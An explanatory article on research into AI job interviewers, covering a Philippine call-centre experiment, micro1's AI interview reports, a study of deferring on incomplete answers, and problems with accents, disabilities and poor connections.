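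Applicants asked the AI fewer questions than they asked human interviewers, which Jabarian and Henkel count in the AI's favour. In the human interviews, applicants who asked more questions were less likely to get an offer, and the researchers suggest that the AI's consistent prompting left less to clarify. But asking fewer questions could be harmful in other settings. An applicant ought to ask if she is unsure how her experience fits a question, such as whether helping in her aunt's shop counts as customer service experience.

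Recruiters took about twice as long to review interviews conducted by the AI as those conducted by people, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the experiment ended, but the company had no part in the analysis.

### What makes an interview structured

Research on hiring has long found that structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes a structured interview as one in which all candidates get the same questions. Researchers usually also expect interviewers to rate the answers against the same criteria. In an unstructured interview, interviewers ask whatever seems useful and form a general impression. A 2022 reanalysis by the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates of how well many selection methods predict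 job performance, but still ranked structured interviews first.

"Predict" here means that people with higher interview scores tend to perform better in the job. Scores can do this even if not everyone understood the questions in the same way. A structured interview can be more flexible than a structured form, since some versions allow follow-up questions.

The recruiters and the AI in the Philippines both had a structured guide, so the experiment compared two ways of following it, not structured and unstructured interviews. The AI's interviews led to more job starts and higher retention, but the experiment did not find better performance. The results are consistent with the older research but do not test it directly. Chicago Booth reports that Jabarian thinks today's voice AI best suits jobs with many applicants and a structured interview. A benefits interview might meet both conditions,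 but the office would have to check whether the AI's questions led to correct decisions, which retention figures don't measure.

### Choosing the AI or refusing it

When PSG let applicants choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. If they did not choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. That call may have swayed some of them. Convenience probably mattered too, because the AI was always available. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it.

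An employer could hold an applicant's choice of interviewer against them. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model, built on data from the experiment, in which weaker applicants end up worse off when employers treat the choice as information about ability than when employers assign interviewers at random. PSG's recruiters could not see whether people who applied remotely had chosen their interviewer, and other employers could easily copy this protection.

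In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue talking to an AI, and in another 7% the system failed. General telephone problems affected 11% of AI interviews and 10% of human ones. The results for offers and retention include the applicants whose interviews failed, so the AI did better on average despite these problems.

Applicants who answered a survey were about as willing to recommend the company after an AI interview (8.97 out of 10) as after a human one (8.84). They found the AI interviews about as stressful as the human ones but less natural. Of those interviewed by the AI, 3.3% reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a human. Only 14% of the people invited completed the survey, and those who had refused to talk to the AI may have been less likely to complete it.

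### Interview reports on a quarter of the applicants

People may be less willing to talk to an AI when doing so adds a step to their application. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with the recruitment platform micro1. Its AI interviews people for 30 to 40 minutes about the skills a job requires, then writes a report for the recruiter. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1.

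In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four technical jobs and 1,108 of them completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a recruiter who saw the report or to one who saw only the CV and an automatic score based on the CV. A hiring manager who didn't know about the experiment then interviewed the people on both shortlists. Shortlisted people whose recruiter had seen the report passed 46% of the time, compared with 29% for the others.

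In the second experiment, the AI interview was part of the normal hiring process for one group of applicants for a junior web developer job. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. In the AI group, 19 passed the final interview, compared with 12 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Both experiments measured success by a human interview, so they do not show who would have done the job better.

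In both experiments, only about a quarter of the people invited completed the AI interview. In the second, recruiters could have shortlisted any of the 19,133 people who did not complete it, but in practice they ignored them. As in Michigan, not responding was enough to decide the outcome, although here people lost the chance of a job rather than being found to have committed fraud.

Aka and colleagues suggest that people who completed the interview were more motivated to find work. Five months later, even those who had failed it were more likely to list a new job on LinkedIn than those who had not completed it (21% compared with 16%). Women and more experienced applicants were slightly more likely to drop out, but everything the researchers knew about applicants explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Some of those who did may have lacked a quiet room, a reliable connection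 or time.

Another interview format discouraged more of the applicants an employer might want. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) studied interviews that applicants complete online without an interviewer. According to Aka and colleagues, requiring such an interview and having an AI assess it cut the number of applicants who continued by about 53%, with the largest effect among women and the best-qualified applicants. Avery and colleagues also found cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that were absent from the AI's. An employer using the AI could therefore assess the remaining applicants more fairly but still lose women it would have hired.

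In its report, the micro1 AI rates each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior". In the second experiment, about 21% of those who completed the interview had at least one required skill on their CV that the AI rated "Not Familiar". Aka and colleagues treat this as misreporting. An outside expert checked 60 transcripts and agreed with the AI on 96% of the skills, but both were judging whether the person had shown the skill in the interview. Someone who knows a programming language but misunderstood the questions could get the same rating as someone who has never used it. The report links to the video and transcript, which might reveal the misunderstanding, but recruiters typically don't open them.

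### No evidence of a skill and evidence of no skill

Suppose an interviewer asks two candidates how they dealt with an angry customer. One says she calmed the customer down and kept his business, but doesn't explain how. The other says he hung up on the customer. Her answer doesn't show whether she has the skill, while his is evidence that he handles customers badly. If a recruiter sees only a low score for each, both candidates look unsuitable.

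In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) tested whether an AI could tell poor interview answers from incomplete ones. The test used 540 invented answers for jobs in software engineering, customer support and operations. An AI model wrote good, poor and incomplete answers to each question, each in three wordings. A separate AI assessment labelled the evidence in every answer as positive, negative or insufficient on three criteria.

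The strictest version of the method rejected a candidate with negative evidence on any criterion, advanced one with positive evidence on all three, and deferred in every other case. The AI had to support its labels with quotations, and the software checked that these appeared in the answer. Finally, the system compared the three wordings. If they meant the same thing but did not all lead to the same decision to advance or reject, it deferred all three.

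The table shows the results for the final 216 answers. Coverage is the share of answers on which the system made a recommendation instead of deferring. Disagreement is the share of those recommendations that differed from a reference judgment.

| Method | Coverage | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 4 | 71.3% | 1.95% (3 of 154) |
| Evidence labels | 92.6% | 4.50% (9 of 200) |
| Labels and quotation check | 90.3% | 4.10% (8 of 195) |
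| Labels, quotation check and comparison of wordings | 85.2% | 3.80% (7 of 184) |

Labelling the evidence let the AI decide more cases but did not make its recommendations more reliable. Compared with the scores, the labels led to 46 fewer deferrals and six more disagreements. If each disagreement is a mistake, the scores are better only when a mistake is more than about eight times as bad as a deferral. How much worse a mistake is than a deferral depends on what is at stake, as in the rule for deciding when a question is worth asking.

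Seven of the nine disagreements with the labels alone involved answers meant to be incomplete. In six of these, the AI advanced a candidate when the reference judgment was not to. It apparently tended more to see evidence that wasn't there than to count missing information against the candidate. This would favour the woman who calmed her customer, but it could harm someone whom the missing fact would have excused.

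Comparing the wordings added 11 deferrals but removed only one disagreement with the reference. The other ten deferrals replaced recommendations that had agreed with it. These came from five sets of answers in which the AI had advanced two wordings and deferred the third, so the rule withdrew both recommendations. The same check did much better in an earlier set of 216 answers, where it added 26 deferrals and removed 11 disagreements. A real candidate gives only one wording, so an employer would also need a reliable way to produce the others.

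None of these figures measures accuracy, because AI models produced most of the reference judgments and no independent experts checked them. The same family of models also wrote the answers. Alsayed acknowledges this and does not claim that the method improves hiring.

The invented candidates could not answer follow-up questions, so deferral was the only way to handle an incomplete answer. In a live interview, the AI could ask "What did you say to him?" and often resolve the problem in seconds. If it still has to defer, the recruiter should see that the answer is incomplete and have a way to get the rest. Alsayed warns that deferral may otherwise just move the uncertainty to another part of the process.

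### Accents, disabilities and poor connections

An AI interviewer that mishears an applicant can leave gaps in the evidence. A review by Tirumala and colleagues found that live speech recognition makes more mistakes with strong accents. PSG's recruiters could use recordings to correct a misheard word, but they could not learn how the applicant would have answered a follow-up question that the AI failed to ask because of the mistake. Jabarian and Henkel describe the Philippine accent as close to a typical American one, and the jobs required fluent English. The AI's success there is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a Vietnamese kitchen worker applying for a job in Glasgow.

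*Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) reports that four leading voice systems often treated speech as if it were only a transcript when tested on tasks where both the words and the delivery carried meaning. This could occasionally help a disabled applicant, because a human interviewer may mark someone down for a flat voice or a stammer, whereas a system that ignores delivery would not. But the same system might mistake a long pause for the end of an answer and move on before the person has finished.

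Evidence on disabled applicants is especially limited. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a survey of research on AI recruitment, cites a 2026 review by Guler and Zhu that covers bias against disabled people in AI hiring and how hard it is to decide whether to disclose a disability. Someone who needs extra time or a typed interview may have to reveal a disability to get it. Employers could avoid this by offering these options to everyone. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

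A poor connection can also make someone look uninterested. In the Philippines, an AI model sorted the interview transcripts into types and labelled 12% of the interviews conducted by AI "disengaged", compared with 7% of those conducted by people. The label was for applicants who were unresponsive, distracted or uninterested. Some of them may have been unable to hear the questions, which would not necessarily be clear from a transcript of short answers and silences. An employer should probably treat such a call as an incomplete interview and have a person call the applicant back.
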